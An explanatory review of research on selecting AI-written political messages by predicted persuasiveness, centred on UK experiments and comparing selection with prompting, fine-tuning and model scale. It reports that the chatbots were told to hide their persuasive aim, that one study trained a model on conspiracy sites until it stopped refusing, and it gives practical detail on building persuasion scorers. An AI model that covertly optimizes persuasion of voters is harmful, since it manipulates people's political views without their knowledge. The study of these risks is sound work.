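# Evidence that selecting AI-generated messages by predicted persuasiveness increases influence

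## What selecting messages means and how its effect is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a political position well enough to shift people's opinions. One way to increase this effect is to have the model write many messages and send only the most promising. Suppose a campaign sets up a chatbot to argue that Britain should build more nuclear power stations, and a voter types that they cost too much. The model drafts twelve replies. Several compare the price of electricity from different sources, one grants the point about cost and turns to jobs, and a couple are nearly identical. A second program scores each draft by how much it is likely to shift the voter's opinion, and the chatbot sends the highest-scoring draft. The voter sees only that reply, and the process repeats when they answer.

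Most of the evidence about this procedure comes from the UK experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The effect of selection is the influence it adds beyond what the same model would achieve by sending a single unselected reply.

Each of the twelve drafts is a *candidate*, one of several messages a model writes for the same occasion. *Selection*, or best-of-k, means writing k candidates, scoring each and sending only the top-scoring one. (Machine-learning papers usually write best-of-n.) The *scorer* is whatever ranks the candidates. It can be a person, such as a campaign manager reading the drafts, but in a live conversation it almost has to be software because a person would be too slow.

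Either a reward model or an LLM judge can be used to predict which message will be more persuasive. A *reward model* is a scorer trained on data to predict an outcome. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses, where "better" may mean that people like the response or that a piece of mathematics is correct. A reward model for persuasion predicts how far a reader's opinion will move, and it is trained on past conversations in which researchers measured that movement. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to say which message is better, without any training on persuasion outcomes. A judge takes almost no work to set up, but the messages it picks may not be the ones that move people most.

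### How selection differs from other ways of raising persuasion

Selection chooses among finished drafts. Prompting comes earlier and changes the instructions the model receives, for example by telling it to use plenty of facts. Fine-tuning comes earlier still and changes the model itself. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model is trained further to imitate chosen examples, in this case conversations that had persuaded people. A campaign can use all three methods together, so an experiment has to vary them separately to attribute a result to one of them.

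*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train models on human judgments, describes the reward model in selection as a reranker, not a training objective. It says the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. That is true of the model that writes the messages, but the scorer may need a lot of training. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs from 56,283 conversations. Once a scorer exists, its owner can use it with a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain. Hackenburg and colleagues classify selection as "post-training", a term that elsewhere usually means changing the writing model's internal weights, but their selection procedure leaves those weights unchanged.

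*Personalization* means giving the writer or the scorer information about the individual reader, such as age, party or the reasons behind an opinion. It can be combined with the other methods, because a campaign can put the reader's details into the prompt, the fine-tuning examples or the scorer's input. In the last case, personalization and selection happen in the same step. Given the conversation so far, a scorer with these details can estimate which reply would work best on a 60-year-old Conservative who worries about household bills, for example, rather than on people in general.

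### The comparison that isolates selection

The *persuasive effect* of a message or conversation is the difference in average opinion afterwards between people who received it and a *control group* who did not. In the UK experiments, participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after, and control participants had no persuasive conversation. Subtracting the control group's average removes the drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison slightly misleading. The effect is measured in percentage points on the scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

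Researchers estimate any such figure from a sample, so they report it with a 95% *confidence interval*, a range constructed by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on their own advertisements. It estimated the average effect of a 2018 ad on vote choice at 2.27 points, with an interval from 1.60 to 2.94. If the interval had included zero, the data would have been compatible with no effect, but would not have proved that there was none.

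To measure what selection adds, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups that face the same writing model, with the same instructions and the same range of issues. In one group, the model writes k candidate messages and the scorer picks one; in the other, the model writes a single reply. The unselected version is the *base model*, meaning the message-writing model with no persuasion-specific training or selection added. (In machine learning, "base model" usually means a model with no conversational training, but this one has had that training and is also instructed to persuade.) The gain from selection is the difference in average opinion between the two groups. The control group cancels out of this subtraction, so Hackenburg and colleagues left it out when they estimated the gain. It is still useful for judging the size of the gain, because one point is a larger proportional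 increase on a 3-point effect than on a 10-point one.

A single response generated without selection is statistically equivalent to a random pick from the same pool of candidates, so either can serve as the baseline. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses the random-pick baseline outside persuasion. A model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model was scored only on the margin between its choice and the average of the eight.

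Other comparisons are more common in the literature on AI persuasion, but they don't isolate the effect of selection. Suppose a model's messages move opinion by 8 points without selection and by 9 with it. A study that compares only the selected messages with no message will report an effect of 9 points, although selection added only 1. Comparing selected messages with human-written ones has a similar problem, because the difference depends on both how well the model writes and how well the scorer chooses among its messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools studies comparing models with human communicators, so it addresses whether AI persuades better than people do. A model could do so even if selection contributed nothing. The unauthorized 2025 experiment on Reddit can't isolate the effect of selection either, because selection was used in every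 randomly assigned group that received AI messages.

The right comparison also needs many participants, because the gain is a small difference between two groups whose opinions have both shifted. Suppose people's final opinions vary around the values predicted from their starting opinions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.75 points either way, so the experiment would usually miss a true gain of one point. Detecting that gain 80% of the time would take roughly 6,300 people per arm. Many persuasion studies are far smaller than that, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence against a gain from selection.

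### How large a gain to expect

A simple model shows what the gain depends on. Suppose that, among the candidates for one occasion, true persuasive effects and scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line with some scatter. Then

expected gain = r × s × m(k)

Here r is the correlation between a candidate's score and its true effect, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, where k is the number of candidates. The value of m(k) is about 1.63 for twelve candidates, 1.77 for sixteen and 1.87 for twenty.

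The formula follows from a result about noisy measurement that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies to reward models. If a score is the true effect plus independent noise, a candidate's true effect is, on average, only a fraction as far above the mean as its score is. The fraction is the variance of true effects divided by the variance of scores, which equals r². The top score of k candidates is, on average, m(k) standard deviations above the mean score, and one standard deviation of the score is s/r. Multiplying m(k) × s/r by r² gives r × s × m(k).

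If s = 2 points and r = 0.5, scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the highest-scoring of twelve candidates will look about 6.5 points better than average. Only a quarter of that advantage is real, so the expected gain is about 1.6 points. With twenty candidates, the winner looks 7.5 points better than average, but the expected gain is about 1.9 points. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this gap the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Because of this gap, the scorer's predictions overstate the gain unless they already allow for the noise.

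| Correlation r | Spread s (points) | Gain, k = 2 | Gain, k = 12 | Gain, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gain is zero if the scorer ranks drafts at random (r = 0) or if all the drafts are equally persuasive (s = 0), however many candidates the model writes. Each additional candidate also adds less than the one before. Going from twelve candidates to twenty raises the gain by about 15%, whereas doubling r doubles it. Doubling the gain by adding candidates alone would take more than a thousand of them.

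Both r and s are easy to measure wrongly. The relevant spread is that of the true effects, and measured effects vary more than true ones because every measurement includes sampling error. Hewitt and colleagues statistically separated true variation from sampling error for campaign advertisements and estimated true standard deviations of 1.4 points for the 2018 ads and 0.5 and 0.3 points for two sets from 2020. The 2 points in the example are large by comparison, although conversations with AI move people further than ads do, which leaves more room for their effects to differ.

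The relevant r is the one among candidate messages for the same occasion. A scorer that has learned only that people with moderate opinions move more than people with extreme ones might predict opinion change quite well across a thousand conversations, but it would be useless for choosing among twelve replies to one person. Because selection depends only on how the candidates rank against each other, a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this, and also proves that the same model can do worse than a less accurate one when developers use it for training.

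Real scores are not normally distributed, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the gain. It assumes that a higher score always means a better message on average, but Gao and colleagues found that optimizing hard enough for a flawed score eventually lowers true quality. The formula can also underestimate the gain from a good scorer, for example if most drafts are ordinary and one in twenty contains a striking fact.

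The formula describes one pick, but in the UK experiments the scorer picked again at every turn, and conversations lasted seven turns on average. The gains from each turn probably do not simply add up, because a strong argument in the second turn leaves less room for persuasion in the fifth, and each reply changes what the person says next and therefore which candidates the model writes. If the gains did add up, a total of 1.6 points would need only about 0.23 points per turn, which twelve candidates could supply with r × s as low as 0.14. A single-turn estimate of s cannot be used as the spread across a whole conversation, or the reverse.

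### Three views of what selection adds

The strongest claim for selection is that it makes AI-generated messages much more persuasive. On this view, drafts differ enough to matter and a trained scorer can identify the better ones, so anyone with a modest open model and a good scorer can build a highly persuasive system.

A more sceptical view is that this holds for weak models but may not for strong ones. A highly trained commercial model may produce twelve drafts that are all about equally good, in which case s is close to zero. Selection would then help weaker models catch up but do little to improve the strongest models' messages.

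The remaining view is that the gain comes from tailoring messages to the reader. If a reply persuades one reader but not another, drafts may have similar average effects but very different effects on any particular person. A scorer that has the reader's details could use that variation to choose a draft, but would miss most of it without them.

The first two views make different factual claims about how much a strong model's drafts really differ and how well a scorer can rank them. The tailoring view depends on whether the best draft for one reader is also the best for most others. An experiment can test this directly by selecting messages for every reader and randomizing whether the scorer receives the reader's details.

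## The case that selection adds a large gain

The strongest evidence for a large gain comes from an experiment with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with these models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average without selection, and that selecting from twelve candidate messages increased this effect by 2.32 points, or about a third.

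### The UK experiments

The experiment was the second of three that the team ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and published in *Science* in December 2025. The team recruited English-speaking adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Applicants first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screened out those whose answers were incoherent. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so there were only 42,357 separate Prolific accounts.

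The researchers randomly assigned each participant a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. A participant's opinion score was the average of three ratings: how much they supported the policy, whether they thought it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether they thought it would have good consequences.

The conversations covered 707 policies. The first round in Study 1 used ten from YouGov polls. All later conversations drew on another 697, which the researchers compiled from YouGov topics and GPT-4o's suggestions and then edited by hand.

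The AI always argued for the policy. Its instructions were to win over opponents, to make supporters agree more strongly, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to complete two turns to receive a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. Control participants chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from home.

The researchers also randomized how the AI argued. In most of the persuasive conversations, they told it to use one of eight strategies, which included concentrating on facts and evidence, telling stories, and listening at length before arguing. For the most basic strategy, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

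Study 1 compared thirteen models without selection, and its conversations provided the scorer's training data. Study 2 tested selection and fine-tuning on the two Llama models, and selection alone on three commercial models. Study 3 tested selection on commercial models only. The researchers registered their plans for all three studies in advance.

### How the scorer worked

To build the scorer, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations from Study 1. The paper's main text describes these as conversations with GPT-4o, but Study 1 contains only about 32,000 persuasive conversations with that model. The training data must therefore have included conversations with other models, which matches the supplement's description.

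The researchers cut each conversation at every turn, so a five-turn conversation became five training examples: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. From each fragment, the scorer learned to predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end of the conversation. It therefore scores a reply by the conversation's likely outcome rather than by how convincing the reply is in isolation. In principle, a reply can score well because it asks a question that sets up a good argument two turns later.

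For each fragment, the scorer also had to predict whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how they would later rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and feeling understood. The researchers added these tasks to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorizes quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Overfitting is a serious risk here because one person's change of opinion is a very noisy signal of how good the conversation was. The researchers did not use these extra predictions to choose replies.

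In Study 2's live conversations, the scorer ranked twelve candidates at every turn by the final opinion change it predicted for each. The paper's methods section gives twenty candidates for Study 3, but the supplement gives twelve. The discrepancy matters little because, by the formula given earlier, the extra eight candidates would raise the gain by about 15%.

### The gain on open models

In Study 2, 70% of participants were assigned to talk to one of two Llama models. The researchers had started from versions with no conversational training and chat-tuned them on 100,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues. They then randomized selection and further supervised fine-tuning independently in a two-by-two design, so participants talked to a chat-tuned model alone, with selection, with further fine-tuning, or with both.

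The advantage of this design is that every participant contributes to both estimates. The effect of selection is the difference in outcomes between the 9,647 people who received replies selected by the scorer and the 9,690 who received replies that were not. Both groups are well above the roughly 6,300 people needed to detect a one-point gain, according to the earlier calculation.

| Model | Base | Selection | Fine-tuning | Both |
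|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 6.72 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 7.81 | 9.93 |

The figures are persuasive effects in percentage points. Averaged over both models, selection added 2.32 points, with a 95% interval from 1.89 to 2.75. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no effect. There was no sign that the gain from selection depended on fine-tuning. In all four of the table's comparisons of the same model with and without selection, the gain is between 2.1 and 3.0 points.

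Participants in these groups sent about five messages on average, fewer than the seven turns typical across the three studies, so the scorer made about five choices per conversation. If the gains from those choices added up, each would add a little under half a point. Participants sent fewer messages with selection than without it (an average of 4.8 versus 5.4 with the 8B model, and a smaller difference with the 405B model), so selection did not work by keeping people talking.

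The 2.32-point gain from selection can be compared with the gain from training larger models. Among the chat-tuned models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. By that estimate, selection added about as much persuasion as an 18-fold increase in computation. With selection, the 8B model was 1.3 points more persuasive than the 405B model without it, though the 8B model took about a fiftieth of the computation to train.

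### Where the 51% figure comes from

The study's most widely reported number is larger than any of these. Hackenburg and colleagues write in the abstract that post-training boosted persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but they don't say compared with what. In the table above, selection raised the 8B model's persuasiveness from 5.93 to 8.97 points, an increase of 51%, so the figure is the effect of selection on that model.

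No other post-training method in the study accounts for the gain from selection. Fine-tuning raised the same model's persuasive effect by 13%. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 coincided with a 36% increase. Combining selection and fine-tuning on the 8B model raised its effect by 53%, and nearly all of that increase came from selection.

Selection increased the 8B model's effect by 3.0 points (51%) and the 405B model's by 2.1 points (28%). The 8B model's percentage is higher partly because its base effect was lower. The 0.9-point difference between the gains is also small enough to be due to chance at these sample sizes. For open models in general, "about a third" is therefore a better summary than "as much as half".

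The word "post-training" has caused more confusion than the number. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a news release from the publisher of *Science*, names post-training and prompting as the dominant influences on persuasion. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) has a heading about fine-tuning and prompting, and quotes Hackenburg saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match proprietary systems. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, similarly attributes the gains to post-training on examples of persuasive conversations, and gives the reward model's effect on the small model as the example.

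The version that matched GPT-4o was the base model with a scorer added, and only the scorer was trained on persuasion data. The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B model to argue better, but it reached only 6.72 points. Someone who read only these accounts would probably think that this fine-tuning produced the match with GPT-4o.

With selection, the open model's 8.97 points also matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.55 points without selection in the same study. The difference is well within the margin of error. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 points in Study 3, more than the researchers got from any open model.

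### The argument that this is a lower bound

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their result probably understates what such a scorer can do, because it chose only among replies written under the same instructions. If a participant was randomly assigned to the storytelling strategy, the model wrote all twelve candidates under that strategy, even where a plain statistic would have worked better. This restriction kept the gain from selection separate from the gain from a better prompt, but it also made the candidates more alike, which lowers the spread s in the formula and therefore the gain that selection can produce. A campaign could generate candidates under all eight strategies and let the scorer choose among them.

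Persuasion strategies do differ in effectiveness. In Study 2, the information strategy was 2.05 points more persuasive than the basic instruction, while moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, was 0.77 points less persuasive. Always using the information strategy would have beaten the average of the eight strategies by about 1.6 points.

A campaign can get those 1.6 points without a scorer, though, by using the information strategy in every prompt. Selection across prompts should therefore be compared with the best single prompt. To beat that, a scorer would have to predict when a story or a moral appeal works better than facts, and the researchers did not test whether theirs could. The true ceiling may well be higher than 2.32 points, but the differences between prompts are not a good guide to how much higher.

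The researchers also estimated what a system could achieve by combining everything they had tested. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict opinion change from a conversation's experimental condition: the study, the model, the prompt, the training method (including selection) and whether the conversation was personalized. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, the measured opinion change was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points across all the conversations in the analysis. Among people who had initially disagreed with the policy, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

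The prediction for each conversation came from a forest fitted to other conversations, which guards against the winner's curse. The 15.9 points are therefore a reasonable estimate for the best combinations of conditions, but they measure neither what selection adds nor what a scorer could achieve by choosing across prompts. The forest did not use the text of the conversations, and it could favour the strongest commercial model and the information prompt as well as selection. Selection added less than a point on average to the commercial models, so most of the 6.5-point difference must come from the other conditions.

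### What may explain the gain

The randomization leaves little doubt that switching the scorer on increased persuasion. It is less clear what the scorer contributed and how easily someone else could reproduce it.

The small model achieved its 8.97 points with help from a large commercial model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o that read twelve drafts at every turn and chose one. This scorer ran on OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse to host one like it. An operator with access to GPT-4o could also have skipped the small model and let GPT-4o write the replies, with about the same effect on opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on proprietary models, but supporting that conclusion would require testing a scorer built from an open model, and none of the experiment's arms had one.

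The training data would also be hard to replace. They came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants who reported their opinions before and after. They covered all 707 policies, including the 697 on which the researchers later tested the scorer. For each of those 697, the scorer was trained on an average of about 37 persuasive conversations. Some of its skill may therefore be specific to these policies, such as predicting which arguments work for rail investment. A campaign on a new issue would have to rely on that skill carrying over or collect new conversations. The experiment does not show how much of the 2.32 points would remain on an unfamiliar issue.

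Another possibility is that the scorer mostly rejected bad writing. A small model with light conversational training will sometimes miss the point or repeat itself, and almost any sensible judge would reject those drafts. The study can't separate better writing from predicted persuasion because it had no arm in which a scorer ranked the same candidates for general quality, such as an LLM judge choosing the clearest and most relevant reply. The scorer's training also mixed the two, since it included predicting thumbs-ups and ratings of argument quality. Participants who received selected replies reported learning more, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, but either explanation could account for that.

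This doesn't change the size of the measured gain, but it does affect who could obtain it. If general quality accounts for most of the gain, a campaign could get much of the benefit from an off-the-shelf judge, with no persuasion data. The gain would also depend on how rough the drafts are to begin with. The baseline was a version of Llama that the researchers had chat-tuned themselves, whereas a campaign would probably download the version that Meta, Llama's developer, trained to follow instructions. If that version writes fewer poor replies, selection would have fewer to remove.

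Dropout is a smaller concern. The main analysis leaves out people who left before giving their final opinion, so if selected messages drove away the people they failed to persuade, selection would look more effective than it was. For the 8B model without fine-tuning, 3.7% dropped out with selection and 2.8% without it. For the 405B model, 2.8% dropped out with selection and 2.5% without it. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, the gain fell only from 2.32 to 2.22 points. Even if the extra dropouts in the 8B group had each moved 50 points against the policy, the gain for that model would shrink by less than half a point.

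### Selection compared with training on persuasive data

The weak result for supervised fine-tuning is surprising at first, because the fine-tuned models and the scorer learned from the same pool of conversations. To make the fine-tuning set, Hackenburg and colleagues removed conversations with the six least persuasive models. They then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion moved furthest beyond the prediction. This left 9,270 conversations for the Llama models to imitate.

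The problem with this procedure is that a single conversation's result is very weak evidence of how persuasive the conversation was. The published standard errors imply that people's final opinions varied by about 15 points around the values predicted from their starting opinions. If the true persuasiveness of conversations varies by 2 points, the top quarter by measured change would be only about 0.3 points more persuasive, on average, than the whole pool. Most of those conversations would be in the top quarter because the participant happened to be easy to persuade, so a model that imitated them perfectly would become only slightly more persuasive.

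The scorer's training data were just as noisy, but the scorer learned from all the conversations, including the ones that failed. When a model is trained to predict tens of thousands of outcomes, much of the noise averages out. This is one plausible reason the same evidence was more useful for choosing replies than for teaching a model to write them.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to fine-tuning, because the base model and the version with selection alone each followed one of the eight rhetorical strategies, while the fine-tuned models received none. In Study 2, the eight strategies were on average about 0.5 points more persuasive than the basic instruction. If having no strategy is equivalent to the basic instruction, the true effect of fine-tuning might be nearer 0.7 points than 0.26, which is still less than a third of the gain from selection. The estimate for selection does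 not have this problem, because the models with and without the scorer had matching instructions, both with and without fine-tuning.

A more recent experiment did find a benefit from fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in stages and tested the output of each stage on people. They started with a copy that had already been modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of claims and arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic.

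The last stage was preference optimization, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim. Training raises the probability that the model writes the argument that persuaded readers more, relative to the other. This is the training method closest to selection because it also compares messages, but it changes the model that writes them and needs no scorer when that model is in use.

The experiment had 835 US participants, also from Prolific, in five groups. Each person read a short text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and gave their opinion before and after reading it. One group read a single sentence stating the position. The others read personalized texts written either by the model after one of its three training stages or by GPT-4. Average opinion change was 0.056 for the single sentence, 0.103 after the conspiracy training, 0.178 after the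 fine-tuning on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference optimization. These figures are on the study's own response scale, not in percentage points. Relative to the single-sentence group, fine-tuning raised the persuasive effect from about 0.05 to 0.12.

The contrast with the UK result probably has a lot to do with the models the two studies started from. The UK researchers fine-tuned a model that could already hold a conversation and follow an instruction to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model they had just trained to imitate conspiracy websites, so part of the improvement may be recovery from that training. A group that read texts from an ordinary Llama model would have settled whether it was, but the study had no such group. Their model also had an easier task, because it learned to write single arguments from examples of single arguments, while the UK model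 had to learn to steer a whole conversation from examples of conversations that happened to end well.

The experiment itself also calls for caution, because the comparison between the two fine-tuning stages involved 339 people and the researchers did not preregister the study. GPT-4's personalized texts moved opinion no further than the single sentence did, which is odd given that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points in the UK. The UK experiment is the better guide to making an already competent conversational model more persuasive, because it randomized fine-tuning and selection side by side with thousands of people in each group.

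The result for preference optimization is weaker evidence than it looks. Dalmiere and colleagues drew the preference pairs from the same dataset they had used for fine-tuning, so the last stage added little new information. They also note that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two stages are equivalent. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.06. The experiment might therefore have missed an increase of nearly half in the fine-tuned model's persuasive effect.

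## The case that selection adds little to strong models

The 2.32-point gain came from Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues had chat-tuned themselves. They also tested selection on developer-trained commercial models, as released by OpenAI and xAI. Without selection, these models moved opinion by 9.8 points on average. Selection added 0.63 points (95% interval 0.21 to 1.05), an increase of about 6%, compared with about a third for the Llama models.

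### Results for developer-trained models

Two of these models, GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, appeared in both Study 2 and Study 3. The figures are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Base | Selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| 2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
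| 3 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Pooled across the models in each study, the gain from selection was −0.08 points in Study 2 and 0.80 points in Study 3. Study 2 alone was too small to show that selection does nothing for commercial models. Its 95% interval runs from −1.05 to 0.88, which includes Study 3's estimate. With about 2,000 people in each arm, Study 2 would have detected a true gain of 0.80 points only a little more than a third of the time.

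The two studies don't clearly disagree either. If the true gain were the same in both, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The pooled figure of 0.63 gives Study 3 about four fifths of the weight because its estimate is more precise.

Even if Study 3 used twenty candidates rather than twelve, that would explain little of the gap, because using twelve would only have reduced its gain from 0.80 points to about 0.70.

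Dropout is a bigger concern here than for the Llama models because the gain is smaller. In Study 2, 4.1% of people left before giving a final opinion when the scorer was on, compared with 2.8% when it was off, a difference chance would rarely produce. In Study 3, the figures were 3.5% and 3.1%. If everyone who left had kept their original opinion, the pooled gain would be 0.56 points instead of 0.63. If the extra people who left with the scorer on in Study 3 had each moved 50 points against the policy, that study's gain would fall by about a quarter. Selection probably makes these models slightly more persuasive, but the evidence is less secure than for the Llama models.

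### Which models gain little

The commercial models do not fit the simplest version of the sceptical view, which is that selection can add less the more persuasive a model already is. In Study 3, the two models that were most persuasive without selection, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, gained the most from it. With selection, the March version reached 12.74 points, the highest average for any model in the three studies. The interval around each commercial model's gain extends about 0.9 points either way (about 1.4 for Grok-3), so the true gains could all be equal. Still, nothing in the data suggests that selection stops working once a model is persuasive enough.

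Size does not explain the difference between the two groups of models either. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o took about the same computation to train, according to outside estimates for GPT-4o, and their persuasive effects without selection were within a point of each other in Study 2. Selection added 2.1 points to the Llama model's effect and nothing measurable to GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5, an older model that took perhaps a fifteenth of the computation, also gained nothing measurable.

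The commercial models all had extensive conversational training from their developers, whereas the Llama models had only the researchers' light chat-tuning. In Study 2, which randomly assigned people to models and used twelve candidate messages throughout, selection added 2.4 points more on the Llama models than on the commercial ones, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.5. That difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers could not randomize the developers' training, so some other difference between the groups might be responsible. Testing selection on Meta's own conversational version of Llama would have helped to separate these explanations.

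Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developer-trained models may write more consistent replies, which would give the scorer less variation to choose from. They report the smaller gain but still list post-training, which they define to include selection, among the main sources of AI's persuasive power. The claim that selection hardly matters for strong models is an inference from their figures, not their conclusion.

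### Selection compared with prompts, newer releases and larger models

Comparing selection with other methods of making a model more persuasive strengthens the sceptical case. The same experiments provide estimates for three of these other methods.

| Change | Gain (points) | 95% interval | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on developer-trained models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 | Selection randomized |
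| Prompt to supply facts, compared with the basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 | Prompt randomized |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 | Release randomized, but not what OpenAI changed |
| Ten times the training computation | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | Trend across existing models, extended to larger ones |

The comparison with prompting is the fairest because the researchers randomized both the prompt and the scorer. The prompt to supply facts, which is the information strategy described earlier, added an average of 2.29 points across all three studies, including the chat-tuned models. In Study 3, which had only commercial models, this one-paragraph prompt added 2.81 points. Selection, using a scorer trained on more than 56,000 conversations, added 0.80, so the prompt's effect was about three and a half times as large.

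A bad prompt could also reduce persuasion by far more than selection increased it. Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the listener's own views before arguing, was 3.47 points less persuasive than the basic prompt in Study 3. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 6.3 points, nearly eight times the gain from selection.

An operator can use both a good prompt and a scorer. The scorer selected among replies written under the same prompt, so its 0.80-point gain was in addition to any effect of the prompt. The comparison is more useful for deciding which to try first, since changing a prompt takes almost no effort, while selection requires a trained scorer and twelve drafts for every reply.

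The researchers randomly assigned people to the August 2024 or March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so the difference in persuasion between the two is a sound experimental result. However, the 3.50-point difference includes conversations with selection. Without selection, the difference was 3.15 points, with an interval from 2.32 to 3.99. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the improvement to OpenAI's further training of a model of the same size, but they could not observe what OpenAI had changed.

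Adding the scorer to the August version raised its effect from 8.62 to 8.89 points, whereas switching to the March version without a scorer raised the effect to 11.76. Not every new or larger model offers such an improvement. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than its March version. An operator would have to test new models on people to know which ones to switch to.

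The figure for training computation is the least well supported of the three. Participants were randomly assigned to models, but the models differed in much besides size, including their training data and who trained them. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line through the results for 17 models and extended it to models ten times larger than any they tested. On that line, the 0.63 points from selection correspond to about a 2.5-fold increase in computation.

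The trend is also much less certain among developer-trained models, the relevant ones here. Each tenfold increase in their computation was associated with only 0.32 more points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. It is therefore unclear from these data whether selection would add more to a commercial model than a tenfold increase in computation, or much less.

### How persuasive models are without selection

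Estimates of how well unselected models persuade have risen quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The paper is a fair summary of the early research but a poor guide to current models. It appeared in December 2025, but its search for studies ended that May, and the models it covers run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. More than half of its estimates come from single written messages, not conversations.

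*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models without selection in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about two US policies: raising the federal minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Participants either talked to a chatbot or were in a comparison group, most of whose members watched an unrelated video. For the tuition policy, another group watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

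The chatbots raised the share of people supporting the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. They raised opposition to the minimum-wage increase by 13.6 points. The advertisement on that issue failed to display, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples. That makes the minimum-wage comparison less reliable. All these figures are changes in the share of people on one side of the question, so they cannot be compared directly with the UK results, which measure average movement along a 100-point scale.

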